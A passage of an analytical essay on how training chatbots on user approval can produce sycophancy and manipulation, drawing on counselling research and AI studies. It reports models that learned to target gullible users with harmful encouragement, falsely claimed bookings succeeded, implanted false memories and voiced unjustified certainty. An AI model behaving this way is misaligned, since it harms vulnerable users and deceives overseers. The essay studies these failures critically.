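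Careful wording doesn't fully solve the problem, because users may take even an accurate restatement as agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as implicitly affirming. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that reflective paraphrasing can reinforce what a user says without checking whether it is true. In the cases that *Position* discusses, family members who read the conversations said that users had taken ordinary supportive language as part of their evidence that the chatbot agreed with them. Sharma and colleagues found much more explicit agreement in conversations where Claude validated elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED".

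To avoid this, a model has to add something to its account, such as an ordinary explanation for the noises or a suggestion to talk to someone the user trusts. A convinced user may well reject the whole reply because of the addition. If endorsement of the whole reply were the only reward, training would teach the model to leave the addition out.

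## When seeking endorsement becomes manipulation

A model can also win a user's endorsement by changing her until a false account of her experience becomes true. If two months of conversations with a chatbot convince her that her sister abandoned her by missing the graduation, comparing that account with her current feelings won't reveal the manipulation.

### Where the line falls

Manipulation is changing what a person believes, wants or remembers in ways that bypass their judgement. Some philosophers add that it must be intentional. *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* (Black and Forsberg, 2020) uses a definition that requires intent, in which the manipulator infringes a person's autonomy by "subverting and insulting their decisionmaking powers". Intent matters when deciding whether to blame a counsellor, but it is a poor criterion for a model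 because it is hard to establish what, if anything, a model intends, and the user is affected either way.

It is more useful to ask how the change came about, and in particular whether the influence would still have worked if the user had known what the model was doing and why. A good argument usually passes this test, unlike a question that assumes its own answer without saying so.

Suppose a user writes that she is still angry after a month and can't say why. The model asks what goes through her mind when her sister calls. She says that if she answers, she'll end up telling her sister it's fine. The model guesses that she is tired of always being the one who forgives, and asks if that's right. She says no, it's more that nobody would ever know she had minded. This counts as help even though she might never have found those words alone, because the content came from her, she could easily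 reject the guess, and the question would have worked just as well if she had known its purpose.

In a case of manipulation, the model calls the sister's absence abandonment from the start. It asks the user about other times her sister let her down, but never about times she didn't. When the user mentions that her sister once drove four hours to help her move, the model replies that people often make grand gestures out of guilt. Later it refers to "the abandonment you told me about", although the model introduced that word. People in choice blindness experiments often accept false claims of this sort. Two months later, the user says that her sister has always abandoned her. She reached that conclusion from evidence the model had selected without her knowledge.

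Many real conversations fall between the two. If the user had only said "yes" to the guess about forgiving, it would be hard to know whether the model had described a feeling the user already had or suggested a new one, a question counsellors have argued about for decades.

### Rogers's selective responses

Rogers wanted clients to find their own direction, and people called his therapy non-directive. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists showed that an experimenter could change what a person talked about by murmuring "hm-hm" after certain remarks. *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* recounts that critics immediately used these experiments to argue that Rogers was directing his clients too. It also calls the experiments somewhat naive because they often treated a murmur as a reward regardless of who gave it, to whom and in what setting.

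Charles Truax, who had worked with Rogers, looked for the same effect in real therapy. For a 1966 study, he took 40 short excerpts from recordings of one long and successful case. In each excerpt, Rogers spoke, the client spoke, and Rogers spoke again. Psychologists rated the client's statements on nine qualities, including insight, focus on problems, and how closely the client's way of speaking resembled Rogers's. They also rated how empathic, warm and directive Rogers was. If Rogers had accepted everything equally, those ratings would not have depended on what the client had just said.

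Rogers responded selectively to five of the nine qualities. For example, he tended to be warmer and more empathic after a statement that showed insight than after one that didn't. Four of those five qualities changed in the expected direction over the course of therapy. Only one of the other four changed.

The study covered a single client, and a recovering client will probably show more insight whatever the therapist does, so it doesn't prove that Rogers's warmth caused the changes. But it does make it hard to believe that a listener can be neutral merely by wanting to be. The resemblance in speaking style is a particular problem for anyone who treats "she said it in her own words" as a sign that an idea was hers, because clients can also pick up their listener's words.

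### Steering on purpose

Practitioners of motivational interviewing deliberately steer their clients. Miller and Rose (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, describe its technical component as the "differential evocation and reinforcement of client change talk". They cite a trial that randomly assigned problem drinkers to receive feedback in one of two styles from the same counsellors. Those who received motivational interviewing voiced about twice as much change talk, and half as much resistance, as those the counsellors tried to persuade. In another study, resistance rose within single sessions when therapists switched to directing and fell when they switched to reflecting.

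Miller linked the method to self-perception theory, which holds that people partly work out their attitudes by observing what they say and do. If that is right, a client who argues for quitting may come to want to quit because they heard themselves argue for it. Yet in two early analyses, the amount of change talk did not predict how clients later behaved. A closer look at one set of recordings found that how strongly clients committed themselves did predict it, especially near the end of the session. So a counsellor can get a client to make many statements in favour of change without changing what the client does, and those statements are weak evidence that the client's mind has changed.

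*Motivational Interviewing* (Miller, 1994) separates three things that critics might mean when they call the method manipulative: that it works, that it works on people who didn't ask to change, and that it may work through processes they can't readily see. Only the third is close to the definition of manipulation used here, because a method can be effective, and a doctor can raise an unwelcome subject, without bypassing anyone's judgement.

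Miller and Rollnick offer several safeguards. The counsellor must act for the client's welfare, which rules out using the method to sell products or fill beds in a private clinic. The client always makes the decision, and the counsellor should openly state any hopes that differ from the client's. Miller and Rollnick argue that the method has no basis for working unless the change fits the client's own goals or values.

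Black and Forsberg doubt that respect for a client's choices and concern for their welfare are enough. A bookmaker could respect a thrill-seeker's wishes while encouraging them to place ruinous bets. A well-meaning cancer doctor could steer a patient towards another round of chemotherapy in the mistaken belief that it was best for them. If the doctor was right but the patient had firmly refused, concern for the patient's welfare would conflict with respect for their choice, and the method has no rule for settling the conflict. Black and Forsberg also reject the claim that the method works only when the change fits the client's values, because selectively reinforcing any statement may influence behaviour, even if the statement is unrelated to what the client cares about most.

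In an online question-and-answer session, Miller replied that he sees no conflict with autonomy, because counsellors draw out "the person's own motivations for and ideas about change". But the counsellor still chooses which of the client's thoughts to draw out. Suppose a smoker has five reasons to quit and five to carry on, and the counsellor asks for more detail only about the reasons to quit. The summary at the end will be accurate, and the smoker will probably endorse it, but it will leave out the reasons to carry on.

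I find Black and Forsberg's conclusion more convincing than either side's simpler one. They accept that the method sometimes manipulates, and ask whether the benefit justifies the risk in each use. They think it does when the aim is to encourage people to take medication that prevents HIV, provided services such as sexual health clinics are available. For some decisions about disclosing a diagnosis, they consider a version called decisional balance, in which the counsellor helps the client decide without favouring an outcome. The user with the absent sister has no agreed goal and no medical need to reconcile or break off contact, so no comparable benefit would justify a chatbot steering her.

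### Models that single out susceptible users

A counsellor steers towards a goal that someone can name and criticize, but training on approval pushes a model towards whatever earns approval, which can differ from user to user.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Some of these users would reward encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users' descriptions implied that they made their own decisions. The model had access to these descriptions but was not instructed to treat the two groups differently.

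When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading when that share was even smaller. It also persisted when the descriptions of users didn't mention gullibility, so the model could identify susceptible users from other cues.

With the invented endorsement rates from the graduation example, a model that gave the faithful account to everyone except the 2% who sought validation would raise average endorsement from 79.6% to 80.2%. Training will push towards even that small gain, and a developer watching the average would barely notice it. Zhang and colleagues found similar targeting only when the model had access to users' goals during training.

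Most of the therapy result concerns people who already wanted to do something harmful, so the model exploited them without changing them. In a setting that comes closer to changing the user, the simulated user was unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Users who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, since they built in the pleasant outcome, but it shows a model learning to change a user's choice because the user then gives better ratings.

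The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up to three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but it could also lead the trained model to a different harmful behavior. In a travel-booking setting where the booking tool always failed, the model trained without filtering learned to claim that bookings had succeeded. With filtering, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

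When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but someone checking it for an intention to exploit people would usually have found concern for their welfare instead.

All the users were simulated, the models were small and are now old, and the conversations lasted one or two exchanges. Training on longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to be informative. The experiments show that a reward based on approval can produce targeting, but not how often it does so in products people use.

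### False memories from a chatbot interviewer

Memory experiments test more directly whether a chatbot can change a person to fit its account, because researchers know what really happened. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the five was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though they had come on foot.

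One group answered questions on a form. Another answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. A third talked to a chatbot that used a language model and was instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If someone said "yes" to the question about the car, this chatbot told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later.

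| Group | False memories straight afterwards (out of 5) | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that reinforced answers | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the form, so the problem was the reinforcing chatbot's agreement and added detail, not talking to a machine in itself. People who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, and remained more confident a week later.

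Chan and colleagues had told the chatbot to do this, so the experiment shows how such replies can affect people, but not whether training would produce them. The participants also had no stake in the robbery. People presumably remember their own graduation better than a stranger's video, though they may also care more about which version is true. In a 2025 follow-up, members of the same team had 180 people read an article and then either read a summary or discuss the article with a chatbot. A chatbot that added false details produced more false memories than a misleading summary did.

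A chatbot can also distort a user's account of her life with a small misquotation. Suppose her sister said she had to work, and the chatbot asks, "When your sister told you she had better things to do, how did that feel?" The user may answer the question about her feelings without correcting the quotation, and a warm reply would then reinforce the error.

### Real conversations and later regret

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of such changes in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. They couldn't observe anyone's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation had features likely to lead to it. A smaller model screened out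 irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. When the risk was to the user's beliefs, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. The user's account of why her sister stayed away is an example.

Signs that harm had occurred were much rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, immediately regretted it, and written things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot.

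The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average where there was only potential for distortion. It fell below average where there were signs that someone's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but stayed above average where someone seemed to have adopted a false belief.

Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users see such exchanges in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. The data support that only indirectly, because each conversation had one rating and nobody asked the same users again later, so the comparison is between different conversations. It is also partly circular, since expressions of regret were among the signs of distorted action, and people who have just expressed regret will give lower ratings. The result for false beliefs is more informative. Those users had no complaint because they thought they had learned something.

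Some of this may not be manipulation. The users had typically asked for the verdicts and scripts Claude gave them, and someone who knowingly hands over a decision has not had their judgement bypassed. But when Claude said it was "100% certain" that strangers were stalking someone, nothing in the conversation could justify that confidence, and the user had no good way to see this. Claiming such certainty is much closer to manipulation than writing a message on request.

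To test whether ordinary training would discourage disempowering replies, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them and drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the replies scored highest by a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. Using the reward model therefore did not reduce the problem, though it did not make it worse, as raw user ratings might.

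### Discovery or implantation

Good listening changes how people see themselves. If Rogers shaped what his client said, and motivational interviewers do so deliberately, it can seem unfair to call the same thing manipulation when a model does it. More fundamentally, a feeling may be vague until someone puts it into words, in which case there was no finished experience beforehand for the words to match or distort.

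The reply is right that change alone proves nothing, but it doesn't follow that all changes are equal. A vague feeling still rules out many descriptions, as Gendlin's clients found when they tried a word and it didn't fit. Listeners are also under different pressures. A therapist can make mistakes, but has reasons to care if a client leaves with a false story, and has a supervisor who may notice. Training on endorsement pushes a model towards any story the user will accept. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026) argue in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* that a model that keeps mirroring a passing anxiety can make it seem like an objective fact. They offer no experimental evidence, but the claim is plausible, and a model could do this while sounding like an excellent listener.

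Several kinds of evidence could help to separate a discovery from an implanted belief, though each can mislead on its own.

The simplest test is to wait. If the user drops the word "abandoned" within a week of stopping the conversations, her use of it probably depended on them. If she keeps using it, we can conclude little, because the false memories of the robbery also lasted a week.

Contrary information is harder to interpret. Suppose she learns that her sister spent that day in hospital and had said "work" to avoid worrying her. Her hurt might vanish, even though it was real. A false belief, on the other hand, can persist, and most of the Claude users who had adopted one went on believing it. It is a good sign if she can take the new fact seriously and say what it changes, and a bad sign if she explains it away, as with the four-hour drive.

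A better check is to have a different interviewer, who hasn't seen the model's account, ask the user open questions. If the user gives the same description, it depends less on the first model's wording. She may still be repeating what she learned from that model, so it helps to compare her description with something she wrote before the model offered an account.

Researchers could avoid much of this problem by assigning accounts at random. They would recruit people with a recent family conflict and give half of them an account that stresses hurt and the other half one that stresses anger. Both accounts would have to be plausible given what the person wrote. A week later, an interviewer who didn't know which account each person had received would ask what the conflict was like for them. The figures below are invented to show how to read the results.

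| Result a week later | Describe mainly hurt, after the "hurt" account | Describe mainly hurt, after the "anger" account |
|---|---|---|
| The account had little influence | 62% | 59% |
| The account had a large influence | 80% | 35% |

Because people received the accounts at random, the two groups should have started with much the same feelings, so a large gap between them afterward must come from the accounts. The experiment wouldn't require knowing what any one person truly felt, though it also couldn't identify which individuals had been swayed. Running it with the same model before and after training on endorsement would show whether the training had made the model better at changing people's feelings to fit its accounts.

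## Ways to use endorsement without rewarding agreement

A developer worried about flattery and manipulation could ignore users' verdicts during training, but would then need another basis for rewarding the model. Neither an observer nor a user simulator can tell whether the user felt hurt or relieved by the sister's absence, unless the simulator's profile contains the answer. Training that ignores the user when she says "I wasn't relieved at all" discards the best evidence available.

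A middle view is that developers should reward endorsement but limit its effect on the reward. The user judges what only she can know, such as whether she is hurt. A separate check covers what anyone could verify, such as whether she said she had cut her sister off. If the model's description fails that check, her endorsement can't make up for it.

The separate check can work even if it misses most flattering accounts. In the earlier illustration, when half the users sought validation, 75% endorsed the flattering account and 70% the faithful one. If a checker cancels the reward for one flattering account in ten, and never for a faithful one, the share of flattering accounts rewarded falls to 67.5%, below the 70% for faithful ones. Among flattering accounts, though, training favours those the checker misses, so the checker's catch rate will probably fall over time.

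The designs below differ a great deal in how much evidence they have.

| Design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Separate questions about meaning and agreement | Illustration |
| Checking an account against the user's words | Illustration |
| Learning from corrections | Illustration |
| Verdicts given with hindsight | Training on simulated users, then a test on 200 people making shopping decisions |
| Rewarding accurate predictions | Tests on records of people's purchases, films and places visited |
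| Rewarding what a model learns about the user | Tests on simulated users |
| Penalizing emotional similarity | A proposal with no experiment |
| Evaluation without reward | Used in studies of people's values; the version with planted accounts is an illustration |

### Asking about meaning and agreement separately

After describing a user's experience, a chatbot could ask "Is this what you meant?" and "Do you agree with my view of what happened?" Only the first answer would count towards the reward. The second question gives users a separate place to show that they liked being supported, and it lets the developer compare first answers among users who gave the same second answer.

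| Account | Users who agree with its view | "That's what I meant", among those who agree | "That's what I meant", among the rest | "That's what I meant", overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 40% | 90% | 65% | 75% |
| Flattering | 90% | 82% | 50% | 79% |

The flattering account does better overall, but only because so many people agree with it. The faithful account does better both among users who said they agreed and among those who said they didn't, so a developer who compared accounts within each group would reward the faithful one. This correction is rough, because people who agree with a flattering account may differ in other ways from those who agree with a faithful one.

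The questions would easily handle the paraphrase and the wrong account. The honest guess is harder. The user never said that she was hurt, so she could answer "no" to "Is this what you meant?" even if the guess is right. Adding a third answer, "I didn't say that, but it's true", would fix this. The vague account would still pass, and so would the flattering account if the user sincerely thinks "abandoned" is the right word.

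### Checking the account against the user's words

A second model could check each description against the user's message, which doesn't require knowing what the user feels. It could cancel the reward if the message doesn't support the description, or if the description includes a judgment of someone outside the conversation.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as support. A checker that accepts only what the user has said would turn the model into a parrot. One that accepts anything probable would let vague accounts through, because vague claims are more probable than specific ones. The checker could therefore also ask how much the message raises the probability of a claim:

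specificity = probability given this message / probability for a typical user with a family problem.

With invented probabilities, the claims in the five accounts might come out like this.

| Claim | Given this message | For a typical user | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You haven't been picking up when she calls" | 100% | 5% | 20 |
| "Her absence hurt" | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| "You've decided to cut her off" | 25% | 5% | 5 |
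| "You're carrying a lot of mixed feelings" | 90% | 85% | 1.1 |
| "You were relieved that she stayed away" | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

If a claim needs a probability above 50% and a specificity above 2, the paraphrase and the guess about hurt pass. The flattering account fails on probability, the vague one fails on specificity, and the wrong one fails on both. Specificity works better as a threshold than as a score to maximize, because maximizing it would always favor the paraphrase.

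One drawback of the check is that a user who really was relieved would have to say so before the model could be rewarded for describing the relief, though this at least gives the model a reason to ask. A ban on verdicts could also do serious harm if the absent person had hit the user. In that case, the model should be able to say plainly that this was violence and that the user may be in danger.

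Omissions are harder to catch. If the user has mentioned the missed graduation and the four-hour drive to help her move, an account that includes only the graduation contains no unsupported claim. The checker would need to look for important things the account leaves out, and reasonable people will disagree about what is important.

### Learning from corrections

When a user replies, "No, I haven't cut her off, I just can't talk to her yet", she supplies most of a better account of her experience. A developer could pair the model's original account with a corrected version and train the model to prefer the corrected one, while giving no reward for a plain "yes".

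Under the earlier assumptions, 700 of every 1,000 accounts are right, and users reject 5% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. The model then receives 185 objections, 150 of them to wrong accounts. It learns from only half of its errors, because users don't reject the other 150 wrong accounts, but most of the objections it learns from are correct.

The wrong account would produce the most useful corrections. The guess would produce some, since the user might say she was angry, not hurt. A user who enjoyed the flattering account wouldn't correct it, and she wouldn't correct the vague one either. But her silence wouldn't count as a reward, so training wouldn't push the model to write more like either account.

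A user can still correct the model in the wrong direction. If she responds to the honest guess with "I'm not unsure about anything, she abandoned me", the corrected version is close to the flattering account. The developer could accept that the user isn't unsure, since that concerns her own mind, and record the rest as her view, as in "You feel she abandoned you."

Developers also shouldn't reward the model for receiving fewer corrections. That would favour accounts that are hard to object to, and some people in the 14-day deployment gave up correcting the agent.

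### Waiting for the outcome

A user may judge an account differently once she has lived with its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate advice immediately are partly predicting how it will turn out, and that the advice can distort this prediction. A chatbot can therefore raise its ratings by making people too optimistic. Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

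In their main setting, a customer wants something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't see the specifications and has to ask a chatbot. Training works as follows:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television is 8K.
3. The simulated customer compares two such episodes and picks the better one.
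4. The chatbot trains on these choices.

Ordinary feedback leaves out the second step. When Liang and colleagues trained small models with ordinary feedback, customers' ratings rose while the real value of their purchases fell. One of these models falsely described two televisions as 8K, while the model trained with hindsight correctly answered that none of the televisions were.

They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online, who chose among invented products using replies the chatbots had written in advance. They scored real value as −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Buyers who chose to return the item counted toward the regret rate.

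| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing, yet at first they rated it about as highly as the other one. The hindsight training also carried over slightly to other tasks. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower is better, it reduced the model's score from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate feedback raised it to 0.700.

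Delaying the user's rating of an account of her experience would be most useful when she acts on the account. If the flattering account leads her to send a furious message that she regrets, her later rating should fall. The delay would be less useful if the account led her to do nothing. People in the shopping test who bought nothing received no further information, so they had no new reason to lower their rating of a chatbot that had put them off a good television. Likewise, a user who never picks up the phone won't find out what her sister wanted to say. Delaying the rating wouldn't help with the vague account, because it would still be true a year later.

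The theory is also hard to apply to feelings. Hindsight helps with a television because the chatbot's sales talk can't change the resolution, and the chatbot can't influence any errors in the simulated outcome. But a chatbot's account can change what the user feels about her sister, and those feelings are what she would be judging. After two months of hearing "abandoned", she might sincerely rate the flattering account higher than she did at first.

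### Judging an account by what it predicts

A developer can avoid asking for a verdict at all by checking whether an account helps someone predict what the person does next. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *RLPF*, used this idea to train a model to summarize people's histories. The model read the names and ratings of 50 books, films or places from one person's record and wrote a short summary. A second model, which saw only the summary, tried to pick the person's next choice from four options. The reward was

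reward = prediction score + w × length score,

where the prediction score was 1 for a correct pick and 0 otherwise, the length score favoured shorter summaries, and w set its weight.

The trained summaries were on average 13% better for predicting the next choice than summaries from the same model before training. They were 22% better than those of a model trained on another AI system's ratings of summary quality, and 12% better than the full histories, at about a quarter of the length. The training also helped with 16 of 19 tasks or datasets that the model had not trained on, though it made the summaries worse for guessing a person's age.

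Wu and colleagues worked with purchases and ratings, not conversations. To adapt the method, a developer could hide the user's next message and have a second model pick it out of four candidates, using only the account. Suppose the real message is "She rang again last night and I nearly picked up." The honest guess points towards it, because it describes someone who is hurt but undecided. The paraphrase helps a little. The wrong account points away from it, and so does the flattering one, which describes a settled decision. With the vague account, the second model would be right about 25% of the time, as it would be by chance, so scoring accounts by prediction penalizes vagueness more than scoring them by endorsement does.

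The user mustn't see the account before she writes the message. Otherwise the flattering account could persuade her to cut her sister off and then be rewarded for predicting that she would. This couldn't happen in the experiments on histories, because people had already made the choices that the second model was predicting.

#### An accurate account that the user rejects

Training can reward a model for an account that predicts what the user later does, whether or not the user accepts the account. Suppose the model infers that a user wants to make up with her sister but needs her sister to ask first. If the user rejects this, but three weeks later her sister apologizes and they make up, the model would still be rewarded.

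The account predicted her behaviour, but that doesn't prove it described her experience. She might have reconciled out of guilt, or because her mother begged her to, and a different account could have predicted the same behaviour. Even if the account was right, she couldn't use it while she rejected it, and a model that kept repeating it would be treating its forecast as better evidence of her feelings than her own word.

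The model can still use an accurate account that the user rejects as an unstated guess to help it choose a question, such as "What would you want her to say if you picked up?" The account also gives a developer a reason to look again at the user's "no". But in a reply meant to restate the user's experience, such an account is a failure, or at best premature.

#### Rewarding a model for finding out

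Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, reward a model for learning about the user during the conversation. The model keeps a set of probabilities over possible types of user, such as students who prefer hands-on activities and students who prefer stories. After each turn it earns

curiosity reward = γ × new score − old score,

where γ is a discount slightly below or equal to 1. In one version, the score is the probability that the model gives to the user's true type, minus what it would get by guessing evenly.

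Suppose there are three types of user in the graduation example: hurt and undecided, determined to cut the sister off, and relieved. The model starts by giving each type a probability of one third. It asks whether the user has made up her mind, and after her answer it raises the probability of "hurt and undecided" to 80%. With γ at 1, it earns a reward of 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The vague account would earn almost nothing, because her reply to it would reveal little. The honest guess would earn a high reward even if it was wrong, as long as she corrected it.

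Wan and colleagues report that their method beat ordinary training at both discovering users' preferences and adapting to them, in simulated lessons and fitness advice. Language models played all the users, so the developers knew each user's true type, which nobody knows for real people. Another version of the score doesn't require knowing the true type because it rewards certainty alone. But then a model that became 80% sure that the undecided user was relieved would earn as much as one that became 80% sure of the truth.

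The method also can't correct a bad main reward. Wan and colleagues rely on a theorem that adding a curiosity reward of this form doesn't change the best strategy. If the main reward favours flattering users who seek validation, the best strategy is still to flatter them, and curiosity would help the model identify them.

### Penalizing emotional similarity

A user who is upset may endorse a reply partly because it sounds as upset as she is. Jiao and colleagues propose to discourage this with a penalty:

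reward = helpfulness − λ × max(0, similarity − τ).

A program trained on 124 million tweets converts the user's message and the model's reply into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their sentiment. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Jiao and colleagues suggest setting λ to 0.1 and the threshold τ to 0.3. Replies with a similarity below the threshold incur no penalty, so the model gains nothing by becoming actively negative towards the user.

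They report no experiment. They propose having experts assess 500 pairs of replies, then running tests with simulated users, and then with adolescents, the group they are most worried about.

The formula's main flaw is that an accurate account of a painful experience will usually resemble the message it describes. The similarities below are invented, but the ranking is plausible.

| Account | Similarity to the user's message | Penalty |
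|---|---|---|
| Guess at hurt and doubt | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Close paraphrase | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Vague | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0 |

The honest guess receives the largest penalty. The flattering account receives a smaller one because "you're right" adds something positive, and the wrong account receives none because relief is so unlike the tone of the message. The suggested settings cap the penalty at 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07. But flattery led by only 0.05 in the earlier illustration, so a penalty of this size could matter, and here it would increase flattery's lead.

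The penalty would also miss the difference between "you believe your neighbours are listening to you" and "you've realized that your neighbours are listening to you", because both sentences express the same amount of fear. Another part of the same proposal, in which an AI judge would apply written principles, handles this much better. One principle favours replies that separate a person's feelings from the facts, so the judge would penalize "realized" but not an accurate description of fear.

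Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to be emotionally neutral could miss real distress and respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm. They would therefore add overrides for crises and use the neutral style only when a classifier detects that the user is highly agitated. But people often most need an accurate description of how they feel when they are highly agitated.

### Using endorsement only as a test

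The most cautious design uses users' verdicts only for evaluation, not as a reward. The scores can still influence which model a developer releases, but choosing the best of five finished models makes a user's "yes" far less unreliable as a sign of accuracy than a million rounds of training on those verdicts would.

Mixing in accounts with known flaws would make a better test than asking for endorsement alone, which a model that had learned to flatter from some other reward would pass. Recruited participants would write about a conflict, then judge the model's account alongside a flattering version, one containing an error, and one written for somebody else. As with Forer's identical sketches, a high endorsement rate would mean little if participants accepted somebody else's account almost as often. Researchers would have to tell participants afterwards which accounts were false, because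 chatbots can easily give people false memories.

Supporters of the middle view can reply that this design finds mistakes without helping the model avoid them. If participants reject a third of the model's accounts, the developer has to improve it using rewards that don't draw on what those participants knew. This is a drawback, but the developer could reduce it by studying the rejected accounts and rewriting the model's instructions, so that a person decides how the model changes in response to the verdicts.

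### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic now both say they don't want models to seek immediate approval. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganizes its public description of how its models should behave around five values: acting on what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency and taking care in their work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

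*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user might later regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has already made. Similarly, the model could ask the user about the account that predicted the reconciliation, but it shouldn't act as though the user had accepted it.

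Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) likewise tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and to consider a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection", a much higher standard than a quick "yes" mid-conversation. It also rules out "empty validation" and treats deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as dishonest. The flattering and the vague accounts of the graduation both fail these standards, no matter how many users endorse them.

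Training may not produce what a developer intends, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. Deciding what to leave out of an account is one of those cases. The constitution forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis, but it also allows Claude to choose what to emphasize out of compassion, as when a grieving pet owner asks whether they could have prevented the death. A model that describes the user's hurt and leaves out her doubts about the work excuse could be sparing her feelings or helping her towards a decision she hasn't made.
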